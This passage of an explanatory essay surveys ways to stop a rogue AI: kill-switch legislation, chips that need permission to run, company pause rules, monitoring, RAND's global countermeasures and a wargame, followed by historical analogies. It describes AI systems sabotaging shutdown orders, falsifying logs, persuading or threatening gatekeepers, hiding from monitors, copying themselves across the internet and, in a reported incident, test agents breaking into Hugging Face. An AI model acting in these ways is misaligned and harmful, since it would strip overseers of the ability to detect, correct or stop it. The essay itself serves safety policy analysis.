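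Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts. They criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

### When all six barriers fail together

Six possible responses sound reassuring, since a rogue AI would have to survive all of them. Suppose that each fails 30% of the time and that the failures are independent. These numbers, and the others in this example, are purely illustrative. The chance that all six fail is

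0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007,

or about 0.07%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a single event that defeats all six, much as one argument might work on every gatekeeper. The chance of total failure becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.101,

or just over 10%, which is nearly 140 times higher. Adding a seventh barrier of the same quality would reduce it by only about 0.05 percentage points. Halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce it to about 5%.

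With an ordinary machine, a flood or a software bug might cause the shared failure. A rogue AI could cause one on purpose by persuading, deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown, or by breaking into the computers that would carry out the order. Colgan and colleagues therefore describe the shared failure as "the situation an adversarial system would try to arrange".

False logs are especially dangerous because people won't use the other five responses until they know something is wrong. If detection fails 30% of the time and nobody acts without it, the whole sequence fails at least 30% of the time, however good the other steps are. A second way of noticing trouble would therefore help more than another way of shutting the AI down. For example, the data centre could measure network traffic with equipment the AI can't reach, and hospitals could report break-ins to someone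 other than the firm running the agent.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main American proposal, the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the government order a shutdown without going to court first. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Lieu points out that subways, factories and jet skis have emergency stops, and that regulators can recall dangerous food, toys and cars.

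The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of compute, and companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

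The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

1. The AI sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million of damage.
3. It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
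4. It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The company would have to keep the model weights and records, and government inspectors would check that it had obeyed. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this request would not suspend the order, and could later appeal to a federal court. The bill would therefore avoid the court delays that Colgan and colleagues expect, at least for the companies it covers.

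The bill would probably not cover the mid-sized firm in their example, because the firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent. It would cover the developer, but the developer has no control over the agent, and the bill gives the Secretary no power over the data centre or the utility. Officials could widen the definitions each year, so they could close this gap. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so the government would have had to argue that the break-in was no longer part of the test.

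A company that defied an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. This would ruin the smallest companies covered, whose AI might bring in about $1.4 million a day. But a company whose AI brings in more than $7.3 billion a year would make more each day than the maximum fine. The Attorney General could also sue, which might worry a large company more.

The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) rejects the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. A switch could cause a disaster if a hostile government or a rogue AI gained control of it and turned off systems that people depended on. But under the bill, officials would send an order to the company rather than operate a switch themselves, and the company's staff could confirm that the order was genuine before using their own controls. Those controls would still need good protection,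 as they already do.

Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of the year. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, it was still in committee in mid-September. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Chips that stop without permission

Backup generators would not keep an AI running if its chips stopped working. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute and stop if the message didn't arrive. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for chips in 2024, Axios reports.

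An AI could defeat an ordinary off switch by blocking the shutdown message, but blocking messages to these chips would shut the AI down. To keep running, it would have to forge the permission, tamper with the chips or gain control of whoever issued the permission. Engineers could protect each message with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Forging a signature would require solving the kind of mathematical problem that Vermeer and Heitzenrater hope even a superintelligence couldn't solve.

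However, the holder of the key would become an obvious target. Anyone who stole the key could keep a rogue AI running, and an attacker could stop every chip that relied on the messages just by interrupting them.

The interval between messages also involves a trade-off. If the service that sends them worked 99.9% of the time, it would still be down for nearly nine hours a year. With a one-minute interval, almost any failure would stop the chips, including those running hospital software. If each permission lasted a week, the chips would keep running through most failures, but a rogue AI could run for up to a week after the authorities decided to stop it. Failures could be made rarer by using several independent services and requiring each chip to get permission from only a majority of them.

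These chips would not affect those already in use. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that they need stronger protection against tampering and that countries would have to coordinate to put them in all leading AI chips. Such chips are therefore better suited to the 2030s than to an emergency next year.

### What companies changed after July

AI companies can act faster than Congress or chip factories. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and introduced a deadline for responding to worrying activity, Fortune (2026) reports. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or test.

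Under the rule, uncertainty leads to a pause. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But staff did get an alert in June and judged that it was no reason to stop. If they made the same misjudgment again, it could still count as finding a false alarm. An hour is also long enough for the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated in July to do as much work as a single agent could do in 50 days.

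OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown, which would remove both the delay and the human judgment. It now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring uses about 20% extra compute.

Anthropic has concentrated on whether AI monitors notice sabotage. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, it tested them on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. Axios reports that half of the attacks were never caught and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed these attacks to be difficult, so the results don't measure how often monitors would miss ordinary misbehaviour. They do show that a fast shutdown rule could often fail to trigger because the monitors hadn't noticed the sabotage.

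All these procedures apply to computers that the developer controls. They would not help with the licensed copy in the colocation data centre.

### Why Britain rejected a switch

In Britain, an amendment from Labour MP Alex Sobel would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or the AI systems in them, during an emergency, according to *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI. ControlAI backs the amendment and campaigns for stricter AI rules. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar proposal in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

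The UK government rejected a proposed AI "kill switch" in September. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. The government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use it or build a similar one abroad, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned about AI, found the decision understandable. He thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective without help from AI providers and infrastructure companies, according to Monitor's Slovenian news report *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*.

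This objection is strong if the AI is attacking Britain from servers abroad. It is much weaker if the AI is in a British data centre, where a minister's order could stop it even though copies of the same model were behaving normally elsewhere. The proposed power would therefore have been useful in some emergencies, but not in all the ones its supporters had in mind.

The government has since sought a different power over foreign companies. In October it proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Inspections might reveal a dangerous system before anyone needed to shut it down, if foreign companies cooperated.

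### Would anyone use the switch?

Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher, thinks people can easily overestimate the technical problem. He told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial" because "you literally unplug a cable". A global shutdown would be almost impossible, but he believes local action could have been enough for the incidents so far.

Colgan and colleagues don't really contradict him. Unplugging a cable is easy for someone who is beside the right computer, knows that the AI is dangerous and has permission to act, but their white paper is about how hard it could be to get such a person there. Vermeer also doubts that companies would use an off switch even if they had one, because a shutdown costs them money and may help their competitors.

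Suppose, for example, that shutting down an AI would cost its owner $100 million, while leaving a rogue AI running would do $10 billion of damage. Society would be better off with a shutdown whenever the chance that the AI was rogue exceeded 1%, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million. But if the owner expected to pay for only $1 billion of the damage, it would save money by waiting until the chance exceeded 10%. If the chance was between 1% and 10%, the owner would leave the AI running even though society would be better off shutting it down. Making companies pay for more of the damage would narrow this gap, as would letting an outside authority order the shutdown.

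Dependence on AI would make even an unselfish decision harder, because the more a shutdown would cost, the more evidence people would need to justify it. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the same AI, turning it off might cost society $5 billion. A shutdown would then be worthwhile only if people thought the AI was more likely than not to be rogue, and an AI that falsified its logs could keep them from becoming that confident. Nitzberg warns that people may have to decide before they have all the information.

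The best response is to prepare before an emergency so that stopping an AI is less disruptive. The bill in Congress tells officials to consider partial measures, such as slowing an AI down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to an earlier version. The software company MuleSoft sells a product that can stop a single request, session or agent without closing a customer's whole account. Hospitals and banks could also practise working without their usual AI to learn how a shutdown would affect them and reduce the harm.

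Companies can also agree on the conditions for a shutdown before anyone is under pressure. Eran Kahana, a legal researcher at Stanford, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. An agreed rule doesn't supply the missing information, but it can settle what staff must do without it. They would then need permission to keep the AI running, rather than to turn it off.

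## Could an AI that has spread across the world be stopped?

An AI that copied itself over the internet could be running almost anywhere, so nobody would know which computers to unplug. Its copies could also coordinate their actions. Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes analysed this danger for METR in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024).

### What an AI would need in order to spread

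Unless its weights were already public, the AI would first have to copy them off the developer's servers. It would then need suitable computers. Leading models run on groups of specialised chips, which few people have at home, and cloud companies that rent out such chips often check their customers' identity.

Renting computers also takes money. If a copy needed machines that cost $10 an hour, it would have to earn $240 a day, legally or not, to keep running. Hijacked machines would cost nothing, but their owners might notice and take them back.

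The last requirement is that the AI survive people's efforts to remove it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that treats every machine as disposable and lasts as long as new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each day the agent adds 10% more while defenders remove 8%. The total grows by 2% a day and doubles in about five weeks. If defenders removed 12% a day instead, the total would shrink by 2% a day, but getting down to the last copy would still take about 11 months. It would probably take longer in practice, because the surviving copies would be the best hidden.

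*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum comment, points out that an escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that it could not do all three at full speed because they conflict. A large training run, for example, might make it smarter but would also make it easier to find. The comment suggests that an AI working with a power-hungry billionaire would have an advantage, presumably because it could do much of this work openly.

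### What tests have found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on the separate skills that replication requires, such as buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. A real attempt would require several successes in a row, and a model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time.

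The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably pass cloud companies' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers when it had the chance. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on replication "speculative", the weakest rating on their scale, because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results.

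These findings mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier. Researchers were especially alarmed when agents got onto the internet in the summer of 2026, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face had much of the hacking skill and teamwork needed for replication, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers.

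Small models might spread sooner than large ones. Anthropic has warned that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading on their own across devices such as smart TVs and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Such a model would not have to steal its weights or rent a computer.

*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less new than it seems. Computer worms have copied themselves between machines since the 1980s, and engineers have usually stopped them by fixing the flaws they exploited. A worm that could find new flaws on its own would be harder to stop, but a model small enough to run on an oven's computer would probably be much less capable than the models that broke into Hugging Face.

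Gruetzemacher classifies hostile AIs both by their ability and by how firmly they have established themselves.

| | Little foothold in the world's systems | Deep foothold |
|---|---|---|
| **Modest ability** | A nuisance that resists shutdown but is not hard to contain | A swarm of simple copies that is hard to remove because it is everywhere |
| **High ability** | A recently escaped AI that still relies on computers people can identify | An AI that prepares for countermeasures and may control money or property |

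A highly capable AI that had just escaped would be dangerous, but for a short time people could still find the computers it needed. After that, they would face the worst case in the table.

### The options RAND examined

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and the use of other AIs as ways to counter an AI in the worst case, when it has spread across the world. Michael Vermeer told Vox that he studied this case because "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solved (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

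He assumes that the AI has spread across the world or soon will, and that it is about to cause a catastrophe. He considers only measures that could work globally and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. He excludes local measures, such as cutting the power to single sites, and attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it.

### A nuclear pulse from space

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth creates an electromagnetic pulse. The part most damaging to electronics arrives almost instantly and produces a strong electric field, which causes a surge of voltage in wires and other conductors. At its peak the field is about 50,000 volts per metre, so an antenna one centimetre long would pick up

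50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts,

which could permanently damage small components connected to it. Longer wires pick up more.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal walls would reduce the field about tenfold, so the same antenna indoors would pick up only about 50 volts. Masonry and concrete give less protection, but still a significant amount. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. The large data centres that an attack would target may be especially well shielded. Nobody could find out how many computers would survive until a real pulse was set off.

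The attack would also take many warheads. Bigger bombs would not solve this, because above a certain size they hardly strengthen the field. Exploding a bomb higher up spreads the pulse over more land but makes it weaker. A single burst below 100 kilometres can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. The field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 bursts.

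For a global attack, he supposes that the pulses must cover 10% of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land:

(150,000,000 × 0.10) ÷ 100,000 = 150 bursts.

Covering all the land would take 1,500 bursts. They would have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere and weakens the next until the air recovers. Nobody knows how long the recovery takes. Copies of the AI in places not yet hit would have that time to prepare.

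An electromagnetic pulse might harm people more than the AI. It could disable power lines even if it left computers intact, and data centres, unlike most homes, have generators. An AI with stored backups or shielded robots might then recover while people lacked the electricity and communications they needed to fight it.

A pulse could also start a nuclear war. Unless other countries had agreed to it beforehand, American warheads exploding above them would look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and they might fire back. Vermeer thinks a pulse may not be a viable option, since all these problems would have to turn out well at once. If the authorities knew which buildings to hit, they would have less destructive ways to shut those buildings down.

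### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to keep the AI from making more copies and to stop the existing ones from coordinating. The internet has no central switch because it consists of many thousands of separately run networks that pass data to one another. Engineers also designed it to keep working when parts of it fail.

Routing is one possible target. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and routers use these announcements to direct data. A small group of companies, the Tier 1 providers, own the backbone that connects the rest. If they all withdrew their announcements together, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need to control nearly all these companies at once. Nobody publishes a full list of them, most are probably outside the United States, and automatic safeguards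 might reverse the change. A capable AI might also build its own routes through smaller networks.

Another target is the domain name system, which converts website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. It depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer therefore considers attacking this system more practical than attacking routing. Other computers keep their own records of addresses, so the system would continue to work for a while, but after a day most lookups would probably fail.

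This plan's weakness is that domain names exist for people's convenience. An AI could store the numerical addresses it needed and keep using them, while the people trying to stop it would lose most of the web.

Cutting the physical connections would be harder for an AI to get around. Networks connect to one another in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of the data that travels between continents. There are more than 1,500 active exchanges by one count, and more than 600 cables in use or planned, but disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

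Even that would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. Satellites and companies' private cables would still carry some data. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible in the time available, although a partial one could cut off some regions and slow the rest.

Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, replies that even a partial shutdown could disrupt an AI, though he expects that the AI would still spread. A partial shutdown that slowed the internet could greatly slow the AI's spread but hardly affect its ability to coordinate the copies it already had. If its weights took up one terabyte, the AI could copy them to a new site in about 13 minutes at 10 billion bits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 million bits per second. At the slower speed, it could still send a message of 1,000 characters in less than a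 thousandth of a second.

No form of shutdown would remove any of those copies. People would still have to find them, and would have to do so without the internet. In the earlier example, the AI added 10% to its copies each day and defenders removed 8%. If a shutdown reduced these figures to 1% and 4%, the number of copies would fall by 3% a day. If it halved both figures, the number would keep rising. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services, factories and armies, which all rely on the internet.

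### Sending AI against AI

The remaining option is to release a program that spreads the way the rogue AI did and fights it on the same machines. Vermeer describes two versions.

His RAND colleague Edward Geist came up with the idea behind one of them, "digital vermin". These simple programs would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. They would not have to understand the AI or recognise its copies, but they would have to change themselves fast enough to survive its attempts to delete them. Vermeer is unsure they could. The vermin would also slow down computers that people need. Their makers could build in a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it and use it first.

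The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. It would have to be good at hacking, strong enough to defeat its opponent and reliably under human control. Hacking skill is no longer much of an obstacle, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. The other two requirements may be incompatible, because a hunter that had to wait for human permission might lose to an AI that did not, while one with complete freedom might go rogue itself.

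The hunter would have one large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might be limited to machines it could rent or hijack. If ability depends mainly on compute, this could make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. The advantage would be smaller if the rogue AI had already taken over data centres.

Vermeer thinks using hunter AIs is more likely to work than a pulse or a shutdown, but he calls the idea highly speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humanity could keep other AIs on its side, and their doubt applies to hunters too. Developers could reduce this risk by building and testing a hunter in advance, but somebody could then steal a program designed to spread across the world's computers and resist removal.

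Vermeer suggests combining the options. Hunters could go first, a shutdown could then limit the AI's spread, and a nuclear pulse would be a last resort. The order matters because the measures could interfere with one another. Hunters need a network to reach the rogue AI's copies, so they couldn't reach them after a thorough shutdown, and a successful pulse could destroy the data centres the hunters ran on.

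Gruetzemacher argues that hunters would be too slow to halt an emergency because they don't immediately deprive the AI of anything it depends on. He would have governments first cut off the AI's computers, networks or power, and then use hunters to remove what is left before restoring services. This gives the hunters more time, but they would have to work machine by machine or over whatever parts of the network people could safely reopen.

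### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

All these options depend on the authorities knowing that they are fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which the authorities did not know this. RAND ran the exercise four times with different players, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October.

Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seventeen were current or former government officials, some of them very senior, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In each two-hour session, they played members of the committee of top officials that advises the president on national security.

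In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was behind them. The players had to recommend a response and decide how to prevent further attacks. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents were responsible. The agents had spread through the world's digital systems, had begun to take over factories, and would not communicate.

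The players prioritised identifying the attacker because the best response to one attacker could be the worst response to another. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they would need China's help to lock down networks quickly. It would be very difficult to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

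A week may not be long enough to find out who was responsible, since OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread so far. This is weak evidence about a real crisis, because RAND wrote the scenario and put the AI everywhere from the start of the second half. The players' requests are more informative, since they came from people with experience of government. They wanted a list of the systems that most needed disconnecting and a way to disconnect them without shutting everything down. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and for a private channel to China set up in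 advance. One group realised it might not be able to trust its own phones and email.

The players also disagreed about what to tell the public. Some wanted civilians to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

### Preparing to manage without the internet

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may offer no effective way to defeat an AI that has spread across the world, so preventing such a crisis is essential. He does not rank the ways to prevent one, which include alignment research and a halt to AI development. He is pessimistic partly because he excluded anything that would require long negotiations. Governments that had agreed on a plan before the crisis could take many local measures at the same time. He recommends such planning because a joint response would probably do less damage than global action by one country.

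Part of a joint plan could work automatically. Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers for AI systems that get out of control through their interactions rather than by design. Like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, these would trip quickly and be easy to reset. An AI that was deliberately fighting people would require slower, more drastic steps, each approved by more senior leaders. Normal operations would resume only after someone had confirmed that it was safe.

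Leaders will hesitate to take drastic steps that would themselves kill many people. Suppose that a month without the internet would kill a million people, and that a rogue AI would otherwise kill 100 million. If a shutdown had a 50% chance of stopping the AI, it would save lives on average only if the chance that the AI would attack was above 2%. If preparations such as storing food reduced deaths from the shutdown to 100,000, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Leaders could then probably act earlier, while the AI had fewer copies. Stores of food could therefore help to stop an AI, though these numbers are only illustrative.

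Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no government has acted on their work. Medicine and electricity would also need protection. He wants large power plants to keep a physical off switch that nobody can bypass by hacking, and robots to stop working unless people regularly renew the robots' permission to run. Like the proposal for chips that need permission to run, the robot proposal would make whoever grants the permission a tempting target.

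An AI considering a takeover might also be deterred if it knew that people could survive a shutdown and would therefore be willing to order one. This depends on the AI having something to lose. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should centre its national strategy on resilience, preparing to avoid disaster however AI develops, instead of concentrating on winning the race or slowing it down. This is politically easier than a halt because a country can stockpile food or build backup systems without its rivals' consent. The same preparations would also help in a war or after an ordinary cyberattack. But they would do little against an AI that harmed people without needing a network,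 for example with a new disease.

Preparations would also have to last until the AI was gone, which might take much longer than the first emergency. A dormant copy on a forgotten device could start to spread again when people reconnected the network, and it might have learned from its defeat. Gruetzemacher's one almost certain remedy is to leave the old networks and computers switched off for good and replace them. He doubts that people would choose this unless the AI had come close to destroying them. They would have to live without most modern technology while they rebuilt it, and food reserves meant for a few weeks would not be enough.

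## What happened to societies that tried to keep out a dominant technology?

People who switched off their networks for good would have to live without a technology that others might keep using. Several societies have been in a similar position, some by choice and others because they were too remote for the technology to reach them. A few kept their independence for centuries, while others lost it within two years of an invader's arrival.

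### Japan and the gun

According to the traditional account, Portuguese travellers brought matchlock guns to the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. Japan was in a long civil war, and its smiths were making copies within two years. By the 1590s, when Japan invaded Korea, gunners made up about 30% of its forces (Galindo García, *Tools and regalia*, 2026).

The civil wars ended soon after 1600, when the Tokugawa family won control of Japan. Its leaders ruled as shoguns, or military rulers, until 1867. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, wrote that Japan then returned to the sword and "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" (quoted in lupusyonderboy, *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*). Perrin wished that the story offered a model for nuclear disarmament, and many later writers on gun control have treated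 it as fact.

Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan gave up the gun. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) collects their findings, which show that villagers owned many guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns, while the lord's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. Farmers used guns to hunt and to scare off the boar and deer that ate their crops.

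The dates don't fit Perrin's account either. He thought the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637, but smiths in Sakai, one of the main gunmaking cities, made 3,883 guns in 1653. Their output then fell to about 500 by the end of the century. Galindo García cites an estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation throughout the Tokugawa period.

Perrin was right that gunmaking declined and that the guns hardly improved. The Japanese knew about flintlocks from 1643 but never widely adopted them in place of the less advanced matchlocks. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) reports that Alexander Astroth, one of the few experts to support Perrin, argues that this was government policy and that peace alone would not have caused it. There is good evidence for his view. In 1607 the shogunate made one town, Nagahama, the only authorised centre of gunmaking.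 Smiths there needed approval from the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), and later received a salary whether or not they made any guns, so that they would have less reason to sell them secretly.

The shogunate also restricted how people used their guns. A 1610 law threatened to wipe out any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villages kept watch on their own members, and one man lost the use of his gun because his neighbours thought him selfish. Lords and villagers had an informal understanding that neither would fire on the other. When villagers took guns to a protest, they fired them only as signals.

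This understanding survived a major rebellion. In 1637–38 an estimated 14,000 villagers fought their lords, and government forces killed most of them. One lord then confiscated 324 guns from the remaining rebels in his domain. His successor gave the guns back in 1639, presumably because the villagers needed them for their farms.

Japan's control of firearms is therefore a much better precedent for licensing a technology than for giving one up. Even licensing had unusual advantages there. *A Giant Step Back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, doubted that a closed feudal country during a long peace could show that technology is controllable. A government that faced a well-armed neighbour could not have gone two centuries without improving its weapons.

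### Two centuries of seclusion

The shogunate kept most foreign powers out. In 1635 it forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, and in 1639 it expelled the Portuguese. When Portuguese envoys came from Macau the next year to ask to resume trade, the shogunate executed 61 of the party. It moved the Dutch to Dejima, a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbour. Trade with China, Korea and a few other neighbours continued under tight control.

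This arrangement lasted for more than 200 years, partly because few outsiders had a strong reason to challenge it. Japan was far from Europe, and the English East India Company had left in 1623 because its trade there was unprofitable. The shogunate was also strong enough to stop Japanese lords from making their own deals with foreigners. It required the lords to spend long periods in Edo and to leave their wives and heirs there as hostages.

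By the 1850s, Americans had more reason to come to Japan, because their whaling ships worked the North Pacific and steamships crossing to China needed places to take on coal. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo with four warships, two of them steam-powered, and demanded a treaty. He returned with a larger fleet early in 1854, and the shogunate agreed to open two ports.

Perry arrived in Japan during what Romanchev (2024) describes as one of the largest revolutions in military technology, from the 1840s to the 1860s. Most of Japan's guns were still matchlocks. Japanese scholars had seen the danger, and one of them, Sakuma Shōzan, criticised Edo's coastal defences in 1842, but by then the shogunate was too weak to rearm quickly.

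Seclusion gave Japan two centuries of peace, which most people would consider a good result for any policy, but it left the country unable to refuse Perry's demands. The policy ended because of changes in American ships and trade that Japan could not prevent.

### The Moriori of the Chatham Islands

The Moriori are the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. They share Polynesian ancestry with the Māori and settled the islands some time between about 1000 and 1500. According to Davis and Solomon's entry in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, a chief called Nunuku-whenua ended a period of fighting by forbidding murder for all time. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), which includes a history agreed with the Moriori, concludes that people largely kept this law. The law was easier to keep because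 the islands had plenty of food and no outside enemies.

The first known European visitors came in 1791, when a storm blew a British ship off course. Its crew shot a Moriori man in a misunderstanding over fishing nets. The Moriori elders decided that their own people were partly to blame and devised a ritual for greeting future visitors. Sealers followed, destroyed the seal colonies that had provided much of the islanders' food and clothing, and brought new diseases. Some of their boats had Māori crew members, who took news of the islands back to New Zealand.

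In late 1835 about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed to the islands on a British ship. They wanted land and had heard that the Moriori would hardly resist. The voyage had left them weak, and the Moriori nursed them back to health. The newcomers then began to take the land and kill people who objected.

About 1,000 Moriori men met to decide what to do. The younger ones wanted to fight and pointed out that they outnumbered the invaders two to one. The elders replied that Nunuku's law was a covenant with their gods, and the meeting sided with them. Soon after the men went home, the invaders attacked, killing about 300 people, roughly one-sixth of the population, and enslaving the rest. Moriori elders later recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, from killings, disease and what they called *kongenge*, or despair. Only 101 Moriori remained in 1862. The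 people survived, and their trust had about 2,000 registered members by 2020.

Nobody can know whether fighting would have saved the Moriori. They outnumbered the invaders, but the invaders had muskets and recent experience of war, and more invaders could have followed. The Moriori were probably strongest in the first days, when the newcomers were ill and their intentions were still unclear.

The sea had protected the Moriori for centuries only because nobody nearby had both a reason to come and a ship large enough to carry an invading force. That protection ended once a European ship was available.

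No stronger state stepped in either. James Busby, the British official in New Zealand, warned in 1836 that the expedition might lead to the extermination or enslavement of the Moriori. His superiors did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842 but had no official there until 1855, and the Moriori remained slaves until 1863.

### Conquest with local help

The Aztecs and Incas had even less time to decide how to respond to outsiders. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in 1521. Lakeman's *Conquest of the Incas* (2025) estimates that Cortés began with about 400 Spanish soldiers and later had more than 1,000, against an empire of about 6 million people. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with about 180.

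Counting only the Spaniards who attacked Tenochtitlan is misleading, because most of the people who fought on their side were native warriors. According to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors in the final attack, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his army. The defenders had between 80,000 and 300,000 people, so the two sides may have been about equal in size.

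The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades and fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without such allies. They expected to gain from the fall of the Aztecs. Dominant cities in central Mexico usually taxed their subjects but left their politics and religion alone, and the allies did not foresee that Spain would rule much more directly. Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that many native people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role.

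Disease helped the Spaniards too. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed people on both sides, though far fewer Spaniards. In the Inca empire, an epidemic in the 1520s killed the emperor and his chosen heir, and two of his other sons then fought a civil war. Pizarro arrived just as the war was ending and took the winner hostage.

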